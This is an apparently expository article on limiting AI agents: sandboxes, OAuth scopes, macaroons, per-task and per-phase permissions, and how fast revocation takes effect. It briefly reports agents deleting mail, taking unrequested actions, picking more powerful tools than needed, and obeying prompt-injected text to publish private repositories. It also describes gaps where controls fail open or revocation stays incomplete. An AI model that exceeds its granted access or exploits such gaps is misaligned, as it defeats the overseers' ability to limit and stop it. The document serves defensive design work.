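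The operating system can block an action regardless of which program attempts it. If the kernel blocks the agent's processes from deleting files in a folder, the deletion fails whether it comes from `rm`, Python or a test. Without such a restriction, an interpreter the agent starts can use whatever the agent's account can reach, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out about Windows.

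### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands, which the user has to turn on. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a program that creates a container-like environment, and on macOS it uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can by default write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The default limits on reading are much looser, so commands may be able to read credentials the user keeps in files.

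According to Anthropic, a proxy outside the sandbox controls network access, and the limits extend to every program that a command starts. Claude Code asks the user to approve a domain the first time a command needs it. In automatic mode, a classifier (software that judges whether to allow an action) reviews the addresses instead. The user can also choose whether sandboxed commands run without approval or go through the regular prompts.

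The sandbox covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's other tools depend on separate permission settings. If a command tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user gets a notification and can allow it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide from April 2026. Unlike OpenAI's Control Room, Claude Code doesn't fail closed, so a user who overlooks the warning could wrongly believe the agent is confined.

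Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use at Anthropic, according to the company's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of a post on its engineering blog. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight, and would be more likely to read them. The figure is self-reported and measures interruptions, not whether harmful actions became less common.

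But the number of prompts affects safety, because people who tire of them may turn the protection off. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers proposed a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots, so the user can inspect the changes and reverse them.

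OpenAI's Codex is stricter about the network. In its workspace-write mode, commands can change files in the project folder but can't use the network unless the user allows it. Codex's sandbox, like Claude Code's, covers only some of the agent's tools.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a sandbox that other companies can build into their agents. Microsoft introduced it in June and released it for general use on 7 October 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). A developer lists the files and network destinations an agent needs and chooses a kind of container. MXC uses that container to enforce the list, which the agent cannot change.

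The company's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, which it needs in order to understand how the site runs. It might decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, but MXC is meant to block the change whatever the model decides.

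MXC has four kinds of container, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Process containers are the lightest and work on Windows, macOS and Linux. Session containers, available only on Windows, give the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard, which suits long tasks that involve clicking through applications. The other two kinds are Linux containers for Windows and small, still experimental virtual machines for riskier work.

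Developers can run MXC in a mode that blocks forbidden operations, or in one that blocks them and also records each attempt. A permissive mode records the attempts but allows them unless another protection stops them. Recording is available only for process containers on Windows. It makes least privilege easier to apply, because a developer can see what the agent uses and then write the policy.

This method can also produce a policy that allows too much. If the agent reads the user's tax records during the trial run and the developer copies every recorded file into the policy, the agent gains permanent access to them. Rashidi found that all the enforcement methods in his survey assume an honest policy author and don't protect against mistakes in writing the policy. The developer has to check whether each recorded access was necessary.

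Clubic notes that MXC applies only to programs whose developers have built it in, and only to the tasks they run inside it, so it doesn't protect a Windows computer from every agent on it. Codex and GitHub Copilot already support it, and Anthropic plans to add it to Claude Code. According to Microsoft, the June preview could not yet block specific paths or filter network hosts on Windows, so a developer should check that the installed version enforces these restrictions before relying on them.

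Companies may also want limits that a developer can't relax. In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that policies for process containers would "soon" be available in Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company computers. Administrators could use these policies to restrict an agent more than its developer had. By November, Microsoft was presenting MXC as a framework for governing agents across a company, according to *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026).

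Even under a correct policy, an agent can do harm with the access it needs. The website agent could still delete the code it was supposed to update. Rashidi cites research in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and a sandbox does not prevent such actions if they stay within its limits.

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, now supports MXC, but a sandbox would probably not have saved her messages. The agent had to reach the mail service to do its job, and a rule that allows the connection doesn't distinguish archiving a message from deleting it. The mail service can do so when it checks the agent's token.

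## Limiting an agent with scoped tokens

How closely a token limits an agent depends on what the token can express and on whether the service enforces it.

### How an agent gets a token

Many online services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. Build B, the version of the mailbox assistant that runs on a remote server, would get its token in five steps.

1. The harness sends the user's browser to an authorization server, which issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
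2. The user signs in, reads what access the program is asking for, and approves it.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a short-lived code.
4. The harness exchanges the code for an access token. The server may add a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
5. The harness attaches the access token to every request it sends to the mail service, which checks the token before carrying out the request.

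The user approves the agent's access once, in step 2, and the service then checks whether each request is allowed. The model takes no part in this process and never needs to see the token.

Some tokens are random strings, so the service has to look up what they permit. Others contain that information themselves, along with a signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes it. The table shows the main fields of a signed token for an imaginary mail service that, unlike Gmail, has a separate scope for labeling.

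| Field | Sample value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user's account | Whose mailbox the agent can use |
| Actor | `mailbox-agent` | Nothing by itself, though the service can log the agent separately or apply stricter rules to it |
| Audience | `mail-service` | Which service should accept the token |
| Scope | `mail.read mail.label` | Which kinds of operation the agent can perform |
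| Expiry | 10:15 today | How long the token works |

The actor field is the least settled of these. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. A token can also list earlier agents in a chain of delegation. But according to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, those names are only informational, and the current standard doesn't define how to validate the chain.

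None of these fields limits how many messages the agent can change, so it could mislabel the whole mailbox before 10:15. The token also doesn't show whether a request came from the user's instructions or from a stranger's email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for a separate authorization decision at each tool call, based on the task and the source of the request as well as the credential.

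### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which give agents extra tools, can also use OAuth. Under the current rules (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), the harness requests the token and the MCP server checks it.

When the harness requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for. The server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass them on. Suppose Build B uses one MCP server for mail and another for a calendar. If an attacker takes over the calendar server and collects the tokens it receives, the mail server should refuse them.

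The MCP server also influences which scopes the harness requests. If the harness connects without a token, the server returns an error that can list the required scopes. If the error lists none, the harness requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires. If a developer publishes every scope the server has, the harness will request all of them from the user.

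If the token later proves too narrow, the server returns a different error that names the missing scope. The harness can then ask the user for more access, which the specification calls step-up authorization. It requests the old scopes along with the new one so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. The agent's access can therefore grow but doesn't shrink. If Build B starts by reading mail, then asks to label it, and later asks to send one reply, it can still send mail after that reply.

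Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a local program and communicates with the harness through standard input and output shouldn't use these rules. It takes its credentials from its environment instead. MCP also has no rules for individual tools or their arguments, as Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare. If the mail server should accept only certain recipients, its developer or the harness's developer has to write that check.

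### Finer limits than a scope

A scope called `payments` might let an agent pay anyone any amount. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), which the IETF published as RFC 9396, defines a field that can describe the requested access much more specifically. In the RFC's example, a program requests permission to start, check or cancel a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". A payment service that enforces those details would reject a larger payment, or one to somebody else, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

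These requests are easy to write too broadly. Under a draft of the standard (IETF, 2022), every action in an entry applies to every kind of data in that entry. An entry that lists the actions "read" and "delete" and the data types "messages" and "drafts" therefore permits deleting messages. A designer who wants the agent to read both but delete only drafts has to write two entries. The standard also doesn't define a way for a program to find out what details a service accepts, as the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) notes. A general-purpose agent that connects to an unfamiliar service may have to use ordinary scopes instead.

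Token exchange helps when one agent gives part of its work to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one token for another at an authorization server. Build B could trade its token for one that permits only reading, and give that to a second agent that summarizes newsletters. The authorization server's policy determines whether the new token is actually narrower.

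Another weakness is that most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any program that has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard that makes stolen copies less useful. The authorization server ties the token to a public key, and the program must prove with each request that it has the matching private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it (Spring, *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*).

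DPoP doesn't reduce what the agent can do, because the harness has the private key. According to Silverlock, the proof covers the type of request and its destination URL, but not the request body or a tool's arguments. A valid proof for sending mail therefore doesn't restrict who receives the mail.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the service. The Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, uses them. Each macaroon carries a list of restrictions and a code computed with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but the code doesn't reveal the key.

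Suppose the imaginary mail service creates a macaroon for mailbox 7 with a secret key *K*. The harness restricts the macaroon to reading and labeling before the agent uses it. When the agent hands the newsletters to a second agent, the harness further restricts the macaroon to one folder.

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "mailbox 7")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation: read or label")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "folder: Newsletters")
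```

The second agent receives the three pieces of text and *s2*, but not *s0* or *s1*. When the agent makes a request, the service starts from *K*, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with *s2*. The service then checks that the request meets both restrictions. The second agent could read a newsletter, but not a bank statement in another folder.

To remove the folder restriction, the second agent would need to present *s1*, which it can't calculate from *s2*. Changing "Newsletters" to "Bank" fails for the same reason. The agent can add a restriction, such as an expiry time, by using *s2* as the key for another calculation. Adding "operation: delete" wouldn't let it delete anything, because the service requires a request to satisfy every restriction, and no request can satisfy both "operation: delete" and "read or label".

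This protection fails if the second agent finds a copy of the macaroon from before the restrictions were added, for example in a log, because it can use that copy instead. The service must also reject any macaroon containing a restriction it doesn't understand, since ignoring the restriction would allow access that someone meant to remove.

Gmail doesn't accept macaroons, but Build B's designer could put a credential broker in front of it. The broker would hold the real `gmail.modify` token, check the agent's macaroon, and make approved calls for the agent, which would never see the token. It could also refuse to apply any label that isn't on the designer's list, which would leave out TRASH. Build B could then read and label mail without being able to discard it, a restriction that none of Gmail's own scopes provides.

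### Why scopes are often too coarse

A service's designers choose its scopes before they know which programs will use them or for what, and each extra scope makes the consent page longer and harder to understand. Designers therefore tend to define scopes that each cover one kind of operation across a whole account. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP, and in a similar protocol for communication between agents, as coarse.

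A token's scope can allow an agent to do far more than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected through the MCP server of GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository, a project's collection of files, which takes two read-only tools. However, a classic token with the `repo` scope gives the agent access to every repository the user can access, through about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. A fine-grained token can instead limit the agent to reading that one repository.

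| | Classic token with `repo` scope | Fine-grained read token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the open issues | Works | Works |
| Obey a hidden instruction to publish private code | Works | Fails |
| Fix a failing build | Works | Fails |

Parkinson and colleagues cite a report in which malicious text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The fine-grained token would have prevented this, but it would also block the user's next task if it required changing code. The user would then have to create another token, and someone who has done this several times will be tempted to make a broad one and keep it.

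People tend to leave permissions too broad. The same paper cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Those workflows were ordinary scripts whose needs barely change between runs. An agent's needs vary more, so its permissions are probably harder to get right.

Agents don't reliably make up for this by choosing the weaker tool. In a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, also cited by Parkinson and colleagues, six agents chose a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have been enough.

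### Scoping by task

An agent can receive new permissions for each task instead of holding a standing token. In Silverlock's design, a person writes a template for each kind of task, such as a nightly comparison of accounts that may read three tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, the system allows only what both the template and the user's permissions allow. Templates suit repeated work, but they won't cover every request a user might type.

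Software could instead predict the permissions from the request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests this using 600 synthetic requests for an invented company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15 possible. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Each department also had fixed limits, called a role ceiling, and an agent received a permission only if both the ceiling and the model allowed it.

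Noyan weighted 15 permissions by risk, giving four a weight of 3, eight a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1. An agent with all 15 had a score of 31. The role ceiling alone removed an average of 8.65 points per task, or 27.9%. Adding the model raised the average reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Of the remaining 4.85 points, only about half a point was for permissions the task didn't need.

The 84.4% figure exaggerates the benefit in two ways. The baseline is an agent with every permission in the company, whereas many companies would already limit an agent to one department's permissions. Against that more realistic baseline, the model removed 78.3% of the remaining risk score. The figure also rises when the system removes permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would reach 100%.

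The model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that practical use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged across the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model tested for comparison, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks at its main setting, but its precision was 0.842.

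A better model may not prevent unnecessary grants, because some of the permissions were too coarse. One permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covered both harmless and sensitive records, so no prediction could allow access to one without the other. Noyan proposes splitting the permission by how sensitive the data is.

Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. With the model, the bans never removed anything. Without it, they reduced the risk score of three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The system applied the bans before each task began, so an agent could lose web access just because its department was allowed to read a database. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the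 banned pair. Checking during the task, when the agent tries to use the second permission, should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan has not tested this.

All 600 requests were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would perform under attack. Because the model reads the request before the agent starts, a malicious web page that the agent opens later can't change the prediction. But if an attacker can alter the request itself, the model may grant whatever the attacker asks for.

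### Scoping by phase

Even a well-chosen set of permissions becomes too broad as a task progresses, because the agent keeps permissions for steps it has finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a monitor called PORTICO that withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends.

In one example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second. A written contract for the task lets the agent use the first file from the start and request the second when it needs it. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO creates temporary handles, which are references to the file that work only for stated operations. The agent edits the file and runs the tests. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles, and later attempts to use them fail. The contract does not cover a third file, which contains packaging notes, so PORTICO refuses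 every request for it.

PORTICO keeps a permission open or closes it based on trusted events, such as the result of tests it ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent's own claim that the subtask is or isn't finished doesn't affect the permission.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, an agent tried to reread a file after the subtask had closed. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the comparison system allowed them. In six other cases, a model received a malicious instruction to use its old access to change files, alter version-control data or contact an outside address. The comparison system carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

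The comparison system had no way to withdraw anything, so these results show mainly that PORTICO works as designed. They don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work. PORTICO also hides expired handles from the agent, but that made no difference to safety here. A version that showed the agent a broader list of possible actions but checked its permissions when it acted also blocked every attempt.

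These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Every tool call passes through PORTICO, so the agent has no other route to the file or network.
- A catalog correctly identifies what each call would affect, which is difficult for shell commands.
- Someone has written an accurate contract for the task. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long this takes.
- PORTICO handles calls one at a time, or checks the permission again immediately before each action.
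- The sandbox underneath holds.

Revoking a permission also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the second file contained a password, the password would still be in the conversation.

Closing permissions also prevented some legitimate work. In extra tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 when the system never withdrew a permission. Some contracts closed access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

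### Granting access on request

Even when a token is scoped to a task or phase, it is still hard to know in advance what the agent will need. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover a file or choose a different tool only after seeing earlier results.

The usual approach is to give an agent narrow permissions at first and grant more on request, as MCP's step-up process does. PORTICO's tests suggest that this prevents most of the failures caused by narrow permissions. On tasks that often required extra files, agents succeeded 21% of the time with only their starting permissions, 87% when they could request more, and 97% when they had a broad fixed list from the beginning.

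In those tests, PORTICO used a contract to answer the requests. If a person has to answer them, each one interrupts that person. Parkinson and colleagues report that one vendor of a coding agent found that users approved 93% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but a user who approves nearly every prompt may stop reading them. When an agent works overnight and nobody is available to answer its requests, its task waits or fails.

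Software doesn't always support the process either. In February 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the editor had no way to approve an extra scope during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is one person's report about one version, but a few experiences like that would give users a reason to approve every scope at the start.

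Silverlock would not let an agent gain permissions during a task. If the agent needs more permissions than its template allows, someone has to authorize a new task. The system can remove permissions as the task proceeds. When the agent tries to read protected financial data, for example, the system may cut off its access to outside addresses before returning the data. A person later reviews the log and adjusts the template for future tasks. This avoids approval prompts during a task, but Silverlock acknowledges that broad rules will also block harmless actions.

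Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent can obtain extra permissions by itself, up to a limit set by its owner. Each permission expires and uses up part of a budget, so the agent has a reason to choose a weaker tool or give a permission back early. The proposal forbids some combinations outright, such as having untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside together in one session.

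The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The system multiplies the basic price by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the combination that the agent would have after the request. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent would have one of the three elements and 3 if it would have two. The system refuses a request that would add the third. It also counts elements the agent had earlier in the session, because giving up access to a private repository doesn't remove its code from the conversation.

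In the GitHub attack, an agent that had read the malicious text and then a private repository would have had two of the three elements, so the system would have refused it permission to publish. But the proposal is untested, and a model may not respond to prices. The owner also has to set the limit and the budget well, so part of the original problem of predicting what the agent will need remains. If they are too generous, the agent can misuse a permission until it expires or someone withdraws it.

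## Revoking a token and how long it takes

When someone revokes a token, the authorization server that issued it records that it is no longer valid. The agent keeps its access until the services that accept the token act on that change. This can take less than a second or last until the token expires, depending on how the services check tokens.

### Self-contained and opaque tokens

A service can check a self-contained token by its signature, without contacting the authorization server. This makes checks fast, and agents can keep working if that server goes down. But revoking the token doesn't change anything in it, so a service that checks only the token will keep accepting it until it expires, for example for another 40 minutes if that's how long it has left.

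To reject the token sooner, the service must also check a revocation list, which identifies revoked tokens that have not yet expired. The delay then depends on how often the service fetches a new copy of the list.

An opaque token is a random string, so the service has to look it up with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) defines this lookup. The service sends the token, and the server returns whether it is active and can also return details such as its scope. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013; RFC 7009) defines the request a program sends to the server to invalidate a token. After that, the next lookup shows the token as inactive, and the service refuses the request.

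Looking up a token for every request takes time, so many services cache the answer. A service that caches answers for 30 seconds may accept a revoked token for up to 30 seconds. An operator who doesn't know how a service checks tokens can measure the delay by revoking a test token and sending harmless requests with it until they fail.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Access tokens often expire within an hour, but the refresh token that the harness uses to replace them can last for months. Build B, the version of the mailbox assistant that runs on a remote server, would hold both so it could work overnight without asking the user to sign in again.

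Revoking only the access token or only the refresh token can leave access open. If the operator revokes only Build B's access token, the next request fails, but the harness may use the refresh token to get a new access token, and the agent could be working again within a second. If the operator revokes only the refresh token, the harness can't get a new access token, but the current one may work until it expires.

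Under RFC 7009, when a program revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval, if it supports revoking access tokens. When a program revokes an access token, the server can choose whether to revoke the refresh token too. According to Google's developer documentation, its server does, though a revocation may take some time to have full effect. If a service doesn't document what it does, the operator should revoke the refresh token before the access tokens. Otherwise, the harness could obtain a new access token between the two steps.

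### The exposure window

Propagation is only one part of the exposure window:

```
exposure window = detection time + decision time + propagation time
```

Detection time runs from the agent's first unwanted action until a person or monitor detects it. Decision time runs from detection until someone orders the revocation, and propagation time runs from that order until the last service stops accepting the token. The number of calls the agent can make during these three periods is their total length multiplied by its call rate.

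Suppose Build B makes two calls a second. The user notices a problem after ten minutes and takes another five to decide what to do and find the right control.

| | Self-contained token with 40 minutes left | Opaque token with a 30-second cache |
|---|---|---|
| Calls before the revocation | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Further calls after it | 4,800 | 60 |
| Total | 6,600 | 1,860 |

The opaque token prevents 4,740 calls. Improving the token check further would prevent at most 60 more, so the operator would gain more from noticing the problem sooner.

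The formula weights all calls equally, but a single irreversible call, such as one that publishes a private file or sends money to a thief, may do all the harm. One Gmail batch request can relabel up to 1,000 messages, so 60 calls could change 60,000. For actions like these, withholding the permission or requiring approval works much better than shortening the window.

### Shorter lifetimes, heartbeats and use counts

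Services can revoke tokens faster, or limit what an agent can do before the revocation takes effect, but each method has a drawback. The table gives rough figures for 10,000 agents that each make two calls a second to one service, which refuses any token it can't check.

| Method | Calls a revoked agent can still make | Checks or renewals per second | If the authorization server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
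| Self-contained token lasting an hour | Up to 7,200 | About 3 | Agents stop within an hour |
| Self-contained token lasting five minutes | Up to 600 | About 33 | Agents stop within five minutes |
| 30-second lease, renewed every 10 seconds | Up to 60 | 1,000 | Agents stop within 30 seconds |
| Opaque token with a 30-second cache | Up to 60 | About 333 | Agents stop within 30 seconds |
| Opaque token, checked at every call | Almost none | 20,000 | Agents stop at once |
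| Token good for 50 calls | Up to 50 | 400 | Agents stop within 50 calls |
| Long-lived token, with a message to the service on revocation | A few, if the message arrives | None until someone revokes a token | Agents keep working, but nobody can revoke them |

Except in the last row, the methods that cut off a revoked agent soonest also stop every other agent soonest when the authorization server fails. During an outage, a service could accept tokens it can't check, but it would lose the protection that OpenAI's Control Room gets from failing closed.

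Giving tokens short lifetimes is the simplest method because the service needs no new equipment. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about five minutes. When a revoked agent tries to renew its token, the server refuses, but every other agent also has to stop and renew about every five minutes.

With heartbeats, an agent's permission is a short lence that the agent must keep sending messages to extend. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes such a system for supercomputers, in which machines called coordinators grant the leases. Each agent's machine counts its lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, so it stops work before the lease expires by the coordinators' count. A machine whose lease is about to run out contacts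 every coordinator it can reach, so one faulty coordinator can't cut it off. If too few coordinators are working to approve new leases, the agents have to stop, but the system doesn't expel their machines, so nobody has to register them again after a short outage.

A use count limits how many calls a token allows rather than how long it lasts. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes credentials that let an agent perform a fixed number of operations before it must ask for more. After revocation, the agent can make no more calls than its current credential allows, however fast it works.

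Parakhin tested this in a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per unit of time. After revocation, the agent made 6,000 more calls with a credential that lasted 60 units of time, but only 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. These results match the formula, as expected, because the simulation applies the same rules. In a second simulation, of a bank with ten slower agents, credentials limited by use allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls, compared with 29.9 for timed credentials. Limiting uses therefore helps mainly with fast agents.

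The call limit also applies to each credential separately, so a group of agents can together make more calls than the limit allows. Parakhin, who works at Okta, which sells identity software, estimates that 2% of calls need a renewal when the limit is 50, and 10% when it is 10. The service has to count the calls, because an attacker who controls the agent could falsify the agent's count. If several servers accept the same credential, they also have to share the count. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could use its remaining calls for whatever does the most damage.

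### Messages between services

An authorization server can tell services about a revocation, so they don't have to wait for the token to expire or for their next lookup. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in across services, describes two ways to do this. The Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify others of security events in near real time, such as a user withdrawing an agent's access. OpenID Provider Commands let the provider that signed a user in send a command, such as "Unauthorize", directly to a service that relies on that provider. The service should then end that account's session.

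A revocation message can arrive without having any effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested a system in which agents' calls passed through eight gateways, and two receivers each passed revocations on to four of them. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked an agent's access. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. But the four gateways behind the blocked connection still accepted calls, and 112 of the 225 test calls succeeded, compared with none when the connection wasn't blocked.

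The result shows that a delivery receipt is weak evidence of a completed revocation. It doesn't show how often such faults happen, because the 112 calls were those the researchers had assigned to the four gateways. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues let an agent choose its own calls after the revocation. When the gateways had received notice of the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls in 20 runs, and all of them failed. When one receiver had not passed the notice on, the agent made 344 calls, all of which succeeded, and they made 145 changes to files or databases.

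The researchers would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further changes. Until then, an operator can pause new tool calls for high-risk work, but even that pause covers only the gateways on the operator's list.

Adding a second delivery route can reduce late calls, but it increases traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and suppressed a fifth of the direct messages. With an independent repair route, there were 0.9 late calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a shared log at intervals. The repair route used about eight messages per gateway instead of six. When the researchers suppressed half the messages, it used 9.5, above the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance. A backup route also needs a way to detect missing messages, because a sender that has marked a message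 as delivered may have nothing left to resend.

### Which sub-agents lose access

An agent may already have given restricted tokens to sub-agents when someone revokes its own token. South calls revocation along such chains a largely unsolved problem. The difficulty depends partly on how the tokens were created. In token exchange, the authorization server issues every token, so it can record which token each one came from. The server has no such record when an agent uses macaroons, because the agent can create narrower tokens without contacting the server.

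A service that holds a macaroon's secret key can still reject every macaroon made from the same original. To allow revoking only one delegated macaroon and those derived from it, the harness can add a unique label as a restriction each time it delegates. The service can later reject any macaroon that contains that label. If several services check the same macaroons, each needs the list of rejected labels.

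Other designs make each sub-agent's access depend on its parent's. MiniScope, which Zhou and Zhang discuss in their survey, invalidates session tokens when the user withdraws the authorization behind them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which require a parent agent to prove regularly that it is still live. If the proofs stop, its sub-agents lose access within a limited time, as long as the system's assumptions about clocks and keys hold. A service can also check every parent token back to the first one, but each level of delegation makes the check slower.

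Revoking an agent's permission shouldn't always cut off every sub-agent, because a sub-agent may also have permission from another source. Suppose a mailbox assistant and a travel assistant both have permission to read the user's mail, and both delegate it to the same summarizer, which delegates it to a translator. If the user withdraws only the mailbox assistant's delegation, the summarizer and translator should keep working for the travel assistant.

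Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. They treat the delegations as arrows in a diagram that begins with the people or organizations whose authority everyone accepts. An agent has access if it can be reached from there along valid arrows. Withdrawing a delegation *e* from the diagram *G* should remove access from the agents in this set:

```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
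```

This set contains the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none afterward. In the example, it is empty. If the travel assistant had never hired the summarizer, it would contain both the summarizer and the translator.

One simpler rule cuts off every agent below the withdrawn delegation, including agents that still have another valid grant. Another cuts off only the agents in one organization's records, so it misses sub-agents elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared these rules on 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agents. The first rule was correct in 35.7% of cases. The second was correct in 49.0%, and failed in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organization. The researchers chose the workflows, so these figures don't show how common either mistake is in practice.

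A program can also fail to revoke access when a user withdraws several delegations at once. Suppose two assistants have each delegated access to the summarizer, and the user withdraws both delegations. A program that checks each withdrawal separately will find the other delegation still valid both times and leave the summarizer running. It has to remove both delegations before checking whether the summarizer still has a valid grant.

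The rule also applies only when one valid grant is enough. If a task needs approval from two people, losing either approval should end the task. If an attacker controls the summarizer, the user should revoke all of its access, however many valid grants it has.

The summarizer might also use a surviving grant to finish work it started under the withdrawn one. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose stopping any work that depended on the withdrawn grant unless a fresh check shows that the surviving grant permits exactly the same operation. Their system reports a revocation as complete, incomplete or impossible to determine, and never treats a timeout as success.

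VERA determines who should lose access, but it doesn't transmit that decision. For that step, Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for calls made after the decision to revoke, up to the agent's call rate multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the propagation delay. For an agent making two calls a second with a five-minute token and a ten-second delay, the allowance would be 620 calls. This excludes calls made during the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to revoke access.

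### Revoking a capability through a forwarder

Computer scientists argued over a similar problem decades before AI agents existed. A capability, the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder described, works for whoever holds it. The holder can pass copies to others, and there may be no central list of holders to remove someone from. Critics concluded that nobody could revoke a capability.

In his 1974 doctoral thesis, David Redell proposed making access revocable by giving people an intermediate object instead of the real one. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains the method with an example. Alice can use an object called Carol and wants to let Bob use it for a while. She creates a forwarder, which passes Bob's requests to Carol, and a revoker, which turns the forwarder off. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker. Bob can share the forwarder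 with anyone, but every copy stops working when Alice uses the revoker.

Alice has to set up the forwarder before she gives Bob access. If she gives him Carol directly, a forwarder she adds later won't affect the capability he already has. The forwarder also mustn't return direct access to anything else. If Carol is a mail folder and the forwarder gives Bob permanent links to the folder's attachments, those links will still work after Alice turns the forwarder off.

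A credential broker can do the forwarder's job for an agent. If Build B reaches Gmail only through a broker, the operator can turn off Build B's access at the broker, and its next request will fail even if the broker's Gmail token is still valid. Any sub-agents that use the same broker can lose access at the same time. But the broker must handle every request, so if it goes down, all the agents that depend on it stop.

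### What existing switches cover

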